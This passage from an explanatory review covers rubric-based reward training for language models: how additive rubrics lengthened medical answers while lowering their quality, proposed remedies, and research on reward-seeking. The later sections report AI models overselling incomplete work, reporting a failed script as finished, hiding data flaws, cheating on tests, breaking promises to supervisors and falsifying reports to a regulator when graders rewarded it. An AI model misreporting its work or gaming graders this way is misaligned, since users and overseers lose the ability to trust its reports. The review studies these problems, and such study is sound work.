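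Some of the gain came from useful content. Specific facts accounted for nearly half the rise in the total score, and facts are hard to supply without knowing them. But safety warnings accounted for about a fifth of the rise, though they carried only 8.4% of the weight. A policy can attach the same warning to almost every answer, so this was probably the easiest way to gain points. After training, the answers included such warnings more than twice as often, yet the judges without the rubric rated the answers slightly less safe.

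The imbalance arises because someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer can be wrong, misleading or tedious. As a result, rubrics usually reward adding material and rarely penalize it.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this explanation by following the same questions through training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53), to make more claims (0.44) and to contain more false ones (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with meeting presence criteria (−0.01). Meeting absence criteria was uncorrelated with length. The researchers acknowledge that these are only correlations. Length, completeness and false claims could all have grown during training for some other reason.

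Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found much the same pattern when they trained the same model on the same medical rubrics with a different judge. The trained model met more presence criteria and slightly fewer absence criteria, and its answers became nearly four times as long. The share of sentences that were both correct and necessary fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. A judge without the rubric preferred the trained model's answers only 3.1% of the time. That judge followed the same instructions Mahmoud and colleagues had given theirs, so the replication doesn't show whether other instructions would change the verdict.

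Ryu and colleagues gave absence criteria more weight, but the trained model still won only 8.5% of comparisons, which suggests that the imbalance of weights was not the whole cause. The change probably helped so little because a heavier penalty for the few faults a rubric lists does nothing about unlisted faults.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policy on HealthBench questions, where its overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. They link the smaller fall to HealthBench's rubrics, in which absence criteria hold 22.5% of the weight. But the rubrics can't explain it, because the policy hadn't trained on them and the judges giving these ratings never saw them. A more likely explanation is that the answers lengthened less, becoming 1.7 times as long on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on the other medical questions.

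### Writing, dialogue and following instructions

Medicine may be an especially bad case for rubric training, because a long answer can make urgent advice hard to find. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares rubric-trained and untrained models in four subjects, with three training runs in each. In medicine, two judges without the rubric both preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. In science, one judge almost always preferred the untrained model and the other almost never did. In dialogue, both preferred the trained model, though one only slightly, and in writing both preferred it almost every time.

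The classroom studies also found their largest gains in writing, but here the judges weren't given the rubric. Both judges were language models, though, so they may favour the kind of prose that another language model rewards.

Training on a rubric can make answers shorter. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment with 402 requests containing detailed instructions, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria that experts had checked. The average rubric score on requests held back from training rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the answers became 33% shorter. The experiment was small, and the researchers used the same held-back requests to choose which version of the model to keep, which inflates the score. No judge scored the answers without the rubric. But if a request asks for three sentences and the rubric checks for three, a model can't earn that point by writing more.

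## Experiments that change the rubric and watch the model

Rubric training made medical answers longer, and judges without the rubric rated them worse. The cause could be lenient judge models, rubrics that mostly reward adding material, the length of the answers, or summing points. Researchers can distinguish between these causes by changing one feature of the training, retraining the model and checking whether its answers improve. Most such experiments come from papers that propose a remedy for reward hacking, and a remedy that works is also evidence about the cause.

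### Criteria kept out of training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the most thorough of these experiments. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with long rubrics and additive scoring. They then scored its answers to HealthBench conversations in two ways. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation, the same kind of rubric used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria cover whether the answer makes the right decision for that user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

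Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One user's whole message was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which warns against wordy referrals that distract people from seeking care.

Held-out criteria work as a check only if they cover something the training rubrics neglect. The coverage criteria were also new to the model, and its results on them only improved.

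The size of the fall depends on the judge. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced these scores and agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). It was 19 points with a judge from another company, and only 8 with one from the same family as the training judge. A developer who tests a model with a judge from the same family as the one used in training may therefore miss most of the damage.

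### Testing the other suspects

The researchers then changed one thing at a time. Each row averages three training runs, apart from the untrained model's.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Additive scoring | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Additive, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Additive, with critical criteria counting three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
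| Additive, with a strong penalty for changing the model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria, scored in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Full method: rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Additive, plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Full method, plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length could be part of the explanation, but not all of it.

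The strong penalty restored most of the appropriateness by preventing most of the learning. Weaker penalties lowered coverage and left appropriateness between 25.8 and 27.9. Stopping early wouldn't have helped much either. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model along the way, it lost about 20 of the eventual 32 points in the first 50 of 300 steps.

Changing the weights didn't help. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalised needless tests. Weights are also hard to set. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence, because a judge may separate good from bad answers by a wider margin on some criteria than on others.

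The training judge was the same throughout, so its mistakes can't explain the differences between rows. But the researchers never tried a stronger one. Mahmoud and colleagues found less damage with a stronger training judge, so lenient judging probably accounts for some of the fall here too.

By contrast, appropriateness rose to 66.3 when the researchers trained the same model to copy ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Picking the best of six optimises for the rubric much less than hundreds of rounds of reward do. The copied answers may also have been better than anything the small model would have written itself.

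### Grouping the same criteria

To test conjunctive scoring, the researchers sorted the criteria in each medical rubric into two to five all-or-nothing groups without changing their wording. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss.

Their full method also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the whole group. The method reached 36.8, still 17 points below the untrained model. It reached 48.0, with coverage of 30.5, when combined with a weak penalty for changing the model.

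The researchers had found the incentive before training any model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale where a full score is 100. Under additive scoring, naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Under grouped scoring, naming an item added nothing. A developer could run this check on any rubric with only some judging.

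These results are better evidence against rewarding each criterion separately than for conjunctive scoring in particular. A version that gave partial credit within each group did about as well as the full method (36.3), and so did a single rating of the answer against the whole list (36.7).

These results also don't rule out a fault in the rubrics themselves. When the researchers added one criterion, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, additive scoring reached 34.2, nearly as high as grouping. They exclude this criterion from their method because it requires almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria. But its effect suggests that the original lists had left out something important, and that the model could learn it even as one item in a sum.

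### Ten criteria and two answers

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, split into two groups of five. The decisive criterion is that the answer must tell the patient to go to hospital. Answer A meets all five criteria in the group that contains the decisive one, and none in the other group. Answer B meets every criterion except the decisive one.

| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B |
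|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Conjunctive, two groups of five | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conjunctive, decisive criterion in a group by itself | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Conjunctive, all ten in one group | 0 | 0 |
| Additive, but zero if the decisive criterion fails | 0.5 | 0 |

Grouping removes B's advantage, but it doesn't make A win. B loses the four points it had earned in the decisive group, but it keeps all the points from the other group because the rule still adds the groups together.

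The real rubrics have the same limitation. One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The full method put the question's 32 criteria into four groups. The group about recognising an emergency was worth 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that didn't advise going to hospital could still earn 75% of the reward.

Grouping also changes how much reward the model gains from each improvement. Suppose it meets each of the five criteria in a group half the time, independently of one another. Any four of them all hold in one answer out of 16, so learning to meet the fifth every time adds 0.5 × 1/16, or about 0.03, to the average reward. Under additive scoring it would add 0.1. If the model already met each of the other four 95% of the time, the same improvement would add about 0.41 under conjunctive scoring. Improving on one criterion therefore adds little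 conjunctive reward unless the model already meets the rest of the group most of the time.

With larger groups of criteria, more answers get the same score, and the training algorithm learns nothing from a set of answers that all score the same. When the researchers put all the criteria in each medical rubric into a single group, every answer got the same score in about two-thirds of the sets. Appropriateness was no worse than with several groups, but coverage was lower.

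Under the rule in the last row of the table, A wins. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a rule of this kind, which sets the reward to zero if the answer clearly fails any criterion marked as essential. Someone has to know which criteria are essential, and the judge has to assess them reliably, since a single mistaken fail removes the reward.

Other researchers have replaced the sum differently. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) accounts for dependencies between criteria, so an answer can't get full credit for a step if it missed that step's prerequisite. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply the kind of statistical model that examiners use to estimate ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers. Their method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than ordinary training on the harder medical and science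 criteria, though a reader without the rubric might or might not notice the improvement.

### Where additive scoring did less harm, or none

Judges without a rubric almost always preferred the writing produced after training on writing rubrics, so summing points is not always harmful. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also compares the subjects on four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, leaves out unnecessary material and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The left half of the table shows how much two edits to an answer from before training raised the additive reward. The right half shows how training changed the score on the four criteria.

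| Subject | Edit: naming an item | Edit: adding unrequested substance | Change after additive training | Change after the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Naming an item earned the most credit in medicine, where answers also got worse by the most. But the rubrics rewarded unrequested material in every subject, almost as much in writing as in medicine, and only writing improved. The researchers suggest that a model may work extra material into a story or essay instead of adding it at the end, but they leave the question open. Science rubrics also had only about seven criteria per question, including penalties, while those for the other subjects had about 30 and no penalties, so the experiment can't separate the effect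 of the subject from that of the rubric.

In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the full method, so the rewriting mattered as well as the scoring rule. The full method did slightly worse than additive scoring on a test that asks for exhaustive research surveys, where the user wants a long list.

### Leaving out criteria at random

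A model can more easily exploit a criterion that counts at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly removing some criteria at each step. They scored all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stayed fair.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, also scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. With the full rubric in medicine, Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. The table shows the average score Claude gave over steps 400 to 600.

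| Subject and model size | Full rubric | About 30% omitted | About 50% omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

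The gains in medicine could easily be chance. The researchers repeated one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria omitted, and the second run scored 23.1%, which eliminates the three-point gain in the table. The gains in science are larger, but each is based on single runs.

Random omission also slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria omitted. The peaks were similar, so a developer who can afford a strong judge would do better to stop training at the peak. Omitting criteria makes more sense for a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed.

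Dislike of risk makes random rewards work on people, but it can't explain any benefit here. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer a different explanation. Suppose two answers each score ten points above the average, one because of a single ten-point criterion and the other because of ten one-point criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both leads average five points. But the first lead is ten points half the time and zero the other half, while the second is usually between three and seven. The noisier signal should make the model slower to learn tricks that satisfy one criterion. The researchers call this an intuition and haven't established that it is the mechanism.

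The trick can still work if several criteria in a rubric overlap. One of their medical rubrics, for a question about the age at which children get a common elbow injury, mentions the upper age limit in three criteria, one of which requires a separate section with that title. Omitting such near-duplicates together scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than omitting criteria independently. The 2.8 comes from the setting with repeated runs, and in the earlier pair of runs, omitting near-duplicates together scored 1.1 points lower.

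Randomly omitting criteria does not change the criteria themselves. Another criterion in the same rubric requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and it remains a poor criterion whether it counts at every step or at half of them. Random omission also cannot make up for a quality missing from the rubric.

### Revising the rubric as the model changes

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) begins by showing that model judges often still give credit after the content a criterion asks for has been removed. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had a strong model delete everything that met it, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. When the strong model instead deleted the generic statements and left the substance, the two judges gave credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the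 time, respectively.

Some of this comes from loose wording. In one case, the rubric required the model to ask where a heart patient lived, because checkup schedules vary by region. The model only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge passed it.

MetaRubric changes both the judging and the rubric. The judge gives an answer three scores on each criterion, for whether it satisfies the criterion, contains the required content and supports it with evidence. Only the lowest score counts. Training pauses at intervals to update the rubric. Kinds of criteria that the model fails more often than average gain weight, within limits that stop a minor point from outweighing an essential one. Another model rewrites unclear criteria, such as changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A rewrite takes effect only if it improves agreement with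 a panel of judges on separate answers and a reviewer finds that the requirement is still the same.

On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, MetaRubric did much better than the usual training algorithm. But it did only slightly better than the best of three newer algorithms, which change how the model learns from its rewards.

| Model | Usual algorithm | Best newer algorithm | MetaRubric |
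|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

With one run for each result, the margins over the newer algorithms may be chance.

Comparing versions of Fan and Yoon's method shows more clearly what revising the rubric does. When they froze the rubric's wording and weights, Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench, fell by 3.17 points from 13.02. Removing the evidence checks lowered the original score by 1.22 points. A fresh model trained on the final rubric from the start scored 9.04, barely above the untrained model's 8.83 and below the usual algorithm's 10.56. The revisions seem to have helped by addressing the mistakes the model was making at the time, and may not have produced a better rubric for an untrained model. If people respond similarly, a rubric revised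 around experienced engineers' mistakes may not suit new recruits.

MetaRubric is designed to preserve the original requirements, so it doesn't add qualities that the first rubric left out, except through a general check on relevance, coherence and concision. That check can cut the rubric's part of the reward by up to half. The method also still adds up the scores for the individual criteria.

### Attacking the rubric before training

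*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) targets requirements that are missing from a rubric. Sadler recommended that teachers search for work that meets every criterion but isn't good, and the paper's method, RubricArmor, automates that search. One language model writes an answer meant to pass the whole rubric while failing the task. If the answer passes, a judge that can't see the rubric decides whether it has a serious flaw. If it does, another model repairs the rubric, and the repair is kept only if the flawed answer now loses points and a reviewer approves the change. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

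For example, a rubric for a question about France's capital might check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that puts Paris in Asia would get full marks until the repair adds a criterion about location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics straight from a language model identified the better answer 70.11% of the time, the best rival method 73.97%, and the repaired rubrics 77.09%. Most of the gain depended on having the attacking model write deliberately flawed answers. Accuracy was 71.69% when it only described possible flaws and 72.80% when it wrote passing answers without deliberate flaws. The repaired rubrics were hardly any longer, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

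They then used rubrics for 2,000 ordinary chatbot requests to train three models. RubricArmor had the best result on 13 of 15 measures, though often by a small margin. In a length-adjusted comparison, for example, Qwen3-4B won 42.43% of the time with RubricArmor and 42.15% with a simple checklist method.

HealthBench-Hard tested the three models against physicians' criteria that were not used in training. RubricArmor raised their average scores by 2.0, 3.3 and 2.7 points over the untrained versions, and it was the only method that improved every model on all five qualities measured. One of those qualities was communication, which a model can't easily improve by adding facts.

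These rubrics also used additive scoring, with equal weights, and scores on physicians' criteria rose. This is further evidence that additive scoring doesn't always ruin a model's answers, particularly when the rubric is short. The repaired rubrics averaged fewer than five criteria in one set of test questions. But the results are only loosely comparable with the medical experiment, because HealthBench-Hard uses criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the coverage measure more than the appropriateness measure. The judge in these tests, GPT-4.1, was also closely related to the one used in training.

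RubricArmor finds only flaws that the attacking model can generate and the judge can detect. Yang, Zhang and colleagues warn that a mistaken judge can introduce faults into the rubric. Even a clear criterion needs a judge that applies it correctly during training.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric that catches bad answers may be unable to rank the good ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that this failure matters most because training favours the highest-scoring answers. With a penalty of strength β for changing the model, ideal training multiplies the probability of an answer with reward r by an amount proportional to e^(r/β). If β is 0.1, the multiplier for an answer that scores 0.9 is about 55 times the multiplier for one that scores 0.5. Errors in ranking the best answers therefore affect the trained model much more than errors in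 ranking poor ones, which it soon stops producing. In their calculations, a reward that ranked the best 10% of answers correctly and misjudged the rest soon did nearly as well as a perfect one.

The researchers built such rubrics by showing GPT-4.1 two answers to the same question and asking it to add or refine criteria that would distinguish the answers. Some pairs came from a good model and others from a great one, and some rubrics went through four rounds of this process. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. The last column shows how often the rubric agreed with the researchers' reference judge about which of two strong answers was better, with ties counted as errors.

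| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Agreement on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% |
| After one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% |
| After one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% |
| After four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% |
| After four pairs of great answers from various models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% |

Comparing great answers helped more than comparing good ones, as the theory predicts. In longer training, models began to get worse after about 60 steps with the initial rubrics and after about 160 with the most refined ones. The theory fits less well in the last two rows, where the rubric with the better training results agreed slightly less often about strong answers. Even the best rubrics tied or picked the wrong answer about half the time. GPT-4.1 helped write the rubrics and also made the judgments behind the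 win rates, so some of the gain may reflect its own preferences.

The new criteria don't necessarily correct the bias towards adding material. The largest category of changes, 16.7% of the total, required answers to state or justify something explicitly, while 6.6% introduced penalties or prohibitions. One criterion separated two strong answers about a seriously ill patient by checking whether they mentioned urgent imaging. Doctors should mention it, but a weak answer can include it too. Zhang and colleagues kept the weighted average, which they acknowledge isn't the best way to combine criteria, so the points for mentioning imaging can still offset a wrong diagnosis.

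## Whether trained models keep aiming at the grader outside training

A better rubric changes what a model learns during training, but nobody scores most of the answers it gives afterwards. A medical model that earned points for safety warnings may simply have learned to add warnings. Or it may have learned something more general, which is to work out what a grader is likely to reward and supply that. (A grader is anything that scores the model's work, such as a judge model, a set of software tests or a person.)

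In training, both models would give the same answers and earn the same reward. Afterwards, the first would keep adding warnings whether or not anyone wanted them. The second would change its answers if the context suggested that a different grader, or none, was scoring them.

Researchers call the second tendency reward-seeking. A model can do this without reward hacking, or the reverse, and *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each combination.

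| | The model behaves as intended | The model games the reward |
|---|---|---|
| It reasons about the grader | It considers faking a test result, expects a grader to notice, and does the work properly | It considers faking a test result, expects a higher score, and fakes it |
| It doesn't | It solves the problem | A program playing a boat-racing game circles for points, with no notion of what a reward is |

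A reward-seeking model that behaves well is hard to detect, because its work is exactly what the developer asked for.

### Work that looks more finished than it is

In April 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that the AI models he used oversold their work, played down problems and often stopped before they had finished. He saw this mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results a program can't easily check.

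In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, to restructure some code to handle several operations at once and allow interruptions. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no support for interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the model described keeping the old versions as a deliberate choice for "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the change, it said that it hadn't.

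Another time, a model ran a script to set up some new computers and reported that the job was done, even though the script had failed with error messages. In a third task, the model had to build a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to one of the steps. When asked to show some of the data, the model produced a neat sample and didn't mention the fault, though it pointed it out immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

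These honest replies suggest that the models often had the information and left it out. A direct question may also have prompted a check that the model hadn't made before. Greenblatt accepts that he can't always tell misleading behaviour from lack of ability.

Greenblatt blames poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in training. If a grader penalises a visible failure but overlooks missing work, a model gets a higher reward by skipping the difficult part and not mentioning it. This could happen with any kind of reward, including a rubric scored by a lenient judge, but Greenblatt is guessing at the companies' training methods and doesn't single out rubrics.

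His evidence comes mainly from two models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has released newer ones since. He also uses them in an unusual way, leaving them to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability. He expects people who closely supervise a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this. He put the chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his at about 70%, but thought it would very likely persist where even experts disagree about what good work is.

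There is less evidence about other companies' models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. But a model can cheat on a test without overselling its everyday work, and some people told Greenblatt that overselling was less of a problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

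### Reflexes

Some people who use these models every day think the behaviour is a set of reflexes. On this view, overselling scored well in training, and the model now does it regardless of who is reading.

The argument rests on how the models respond to new information. A model can agree that overselling doesn't work on a particular user, explain why, and then do it again. If it were trying to please the user, it would stop once the user made clear that overselling was annoying. This persistence is a little like surrogation, in which managers keep trying to improve a measure after their pay no longer depends on it.

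Reflexes would also help explain why the models are so useful. People often get good advice from them on program design, where there is no hidden answer to find and no score to raise. A model that treated every request as an exam would waste effort trying to predict how its answer would be graded.

The same people accept that a model may behave differently when a request does look like an exam. One programmer gave models the same task in two ways. When the models received a score after each attempt, they tried to raise the score and found solutions that missed the point. Their solutions were much closer to what the programmer wanted when they received no scores and the rubric was only a description of the kind of thing wanted. This is an anecdote, but it concerns rubrics directly and fits the economists' case for telling a builder what good work is without paying for each item.

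Greenblatt agrees with part of this. He suspects that most of the behaviour comes from a jumble of motivations that did well in training, not from a single coherent aim, and he doesn't think the models are sabotaging anyone's work. But he does think they have a fairly general tendency to appear successful, which a collection of reflexes would lack. More examples of overselling won't show which explanation is right, since both predict them. To find out, a researcher has to change what the model has learned about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too.

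### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model by training them further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and manuals, all written as though a claim about what the grader liked were true. They chose this over telling the models directly because the models might have treated the statement as false or as a test. The documents described what graders reward but never how AI models respond, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

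Their first claims were about choices of programming style in which neither option is better. For example, a programmer can build a list in Python with an ordinary loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. Suppose the documents say that graders prefer comprehensions, and the model starts writing more of them. It might be seeking reward, or it might have inferred that users prefer them too.

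To rule out the second explanation, the researchers gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that graders like comprehensions and users like loops, and another copy learned the reverse. They then compared the two:

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader likes them − share when the grader dislikes them

The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always followed the grader, −100 for one that always followed users, and zero for one with a fixed habit, however strong.

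The researchers checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. In three other tests, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

### Later training, larger gaps

Højmark and colleagues tested four stages of a single o3 training run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest stages, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. The growth in the grader's favour was clear in two of the four main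 tests and mixed in the other two.

The next test put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
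| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise less often than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it had learned the opposite. A fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain both changes. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to a regulator, gave a similar result.

The method also picked out two models that Greenblatt's colleagues at Redwood had trained separately, by rewarding them for passing software tests until they learned to cheat. The average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points for the model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the one based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so learning to cheat on tests seems to have made them more responsive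 to graders in general.

This is much better evidence of reward-seeking than Greenblatt's examples, but it covers fewer of the ways people use models. It comes from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Further training on invented documents may have had side effects that the researchers didn't measure. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that companies normally add before release.

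The test doesn't refute the reflex view of everyday use either. Højmark and colleagues say a model may seek reward on one kind of task and not on another, and they chose programming partly because companies train models heavily on it. A model could seek reward on a coding exercise that resembles its training but act out of habit when it writes a summary for a user.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect. This was one person's course project. Højmark and colleagues, who had needed many attempts to get their own documents to work, had warned that the documents might be the cause if the method found nothing in a new model. Still, the failure is a reason not to assume that every trained model becomes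 a reward-seeker.

Model families may also differ. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments in which models learned from examples of cheating on coding problems. OpenAI's open models generalized the cheating to other problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If reward-seeking does grow in some training runs, developers need to know which ones. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a framework for studying this. It treats a behaviour as a trait and measures the pressures that raise or lower its frequency during training.

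A November paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), does similar accounting with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average is

Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. The first term measures whether answers with the trait are becoming more probable. The second measures changes in the trait within the same answer, and is zero for any trait visible in the text, since the same words always contain the same warning.

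Suppose half of a model's answers end with a warning. If a round of training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9, the first term is 0.05, and warnings rise from 50% to 55%. This can happen even if the grader gives no points for warnings. Answers with warnings might contain more of the facts that earn points, so warnings become more common along with those facts.

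The researchers tested the equation on a model rewarded only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Over 20 updates, the equation accurately accounted for changes in patterns of activity inside the model, although the reward did not depend on them. Reasoning about the grader could spread in the same way, without being rewarded directly, if answers that follow such reasoning tend to score higher.

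van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task. Reward-seeking is one of those strategies. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 updates, split evenly between several kinds of task. Each kind has its own trick, while working out what the grader wants succeeds on all of them. Each update makes whatever works on that task 2% more common relative to what doesn't, and at the start the tricks are a million times as common as reward-seeking.

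| Kinds of task | Updates that reinforce each trick | Updates that reinforce reward-seeking | Reward-seeking compared with the trick at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 1 to 50 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 8 to 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 55 to 1 |

A trick that works on only one kind of task stays ahead of reward-seeking when training contains only that kind, but with ten kinds of task, each trick gets only a tenth of the practice and reward-seeking overtakes it. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a more developed toy model, also concludes that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

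The calculation assumes that what a model learns about pleasing the grader on one task carries over fully to the others. If none of it carried over, the tricks would keep their advantage over reward-seeking however varied the training was. Reward-seeking also competes with other strategies that work on every task, including doing the task well.

### Applying the test to rubrics

The framework and the o3 results cover reward of any kind. The evidence specific to rubrics is the measured drop in answer quality after rubric training, which doesn't show reward-seeking. Mahmoud and colleagues never showed their medical model its rubrics, and it also wrote longer answers on a different test. A habit of adding material would explain both its higher scores and its worse answers. That habit raises scores on almost any rubric that mostly rewards inclusion, so even very varied rubrics could reinforce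 it without the model learning anything about graders.

Højmark and colleagues' method could test whether the medical model adds safety warnings out of habit or to please the grader. One copy of the model would be trained on invented documents in which graders reward warnings and patients dislike them, and another copy on documents in which the reverse is true. If both copies kept adding warnings equally often, the warnings would be a habit, and training with better criteria might remove it. If the copy taught that graders reward warnings added more of them, better criteria could improve the scored answers, but how the model would behave when nobody was scoring would remain uncertain.
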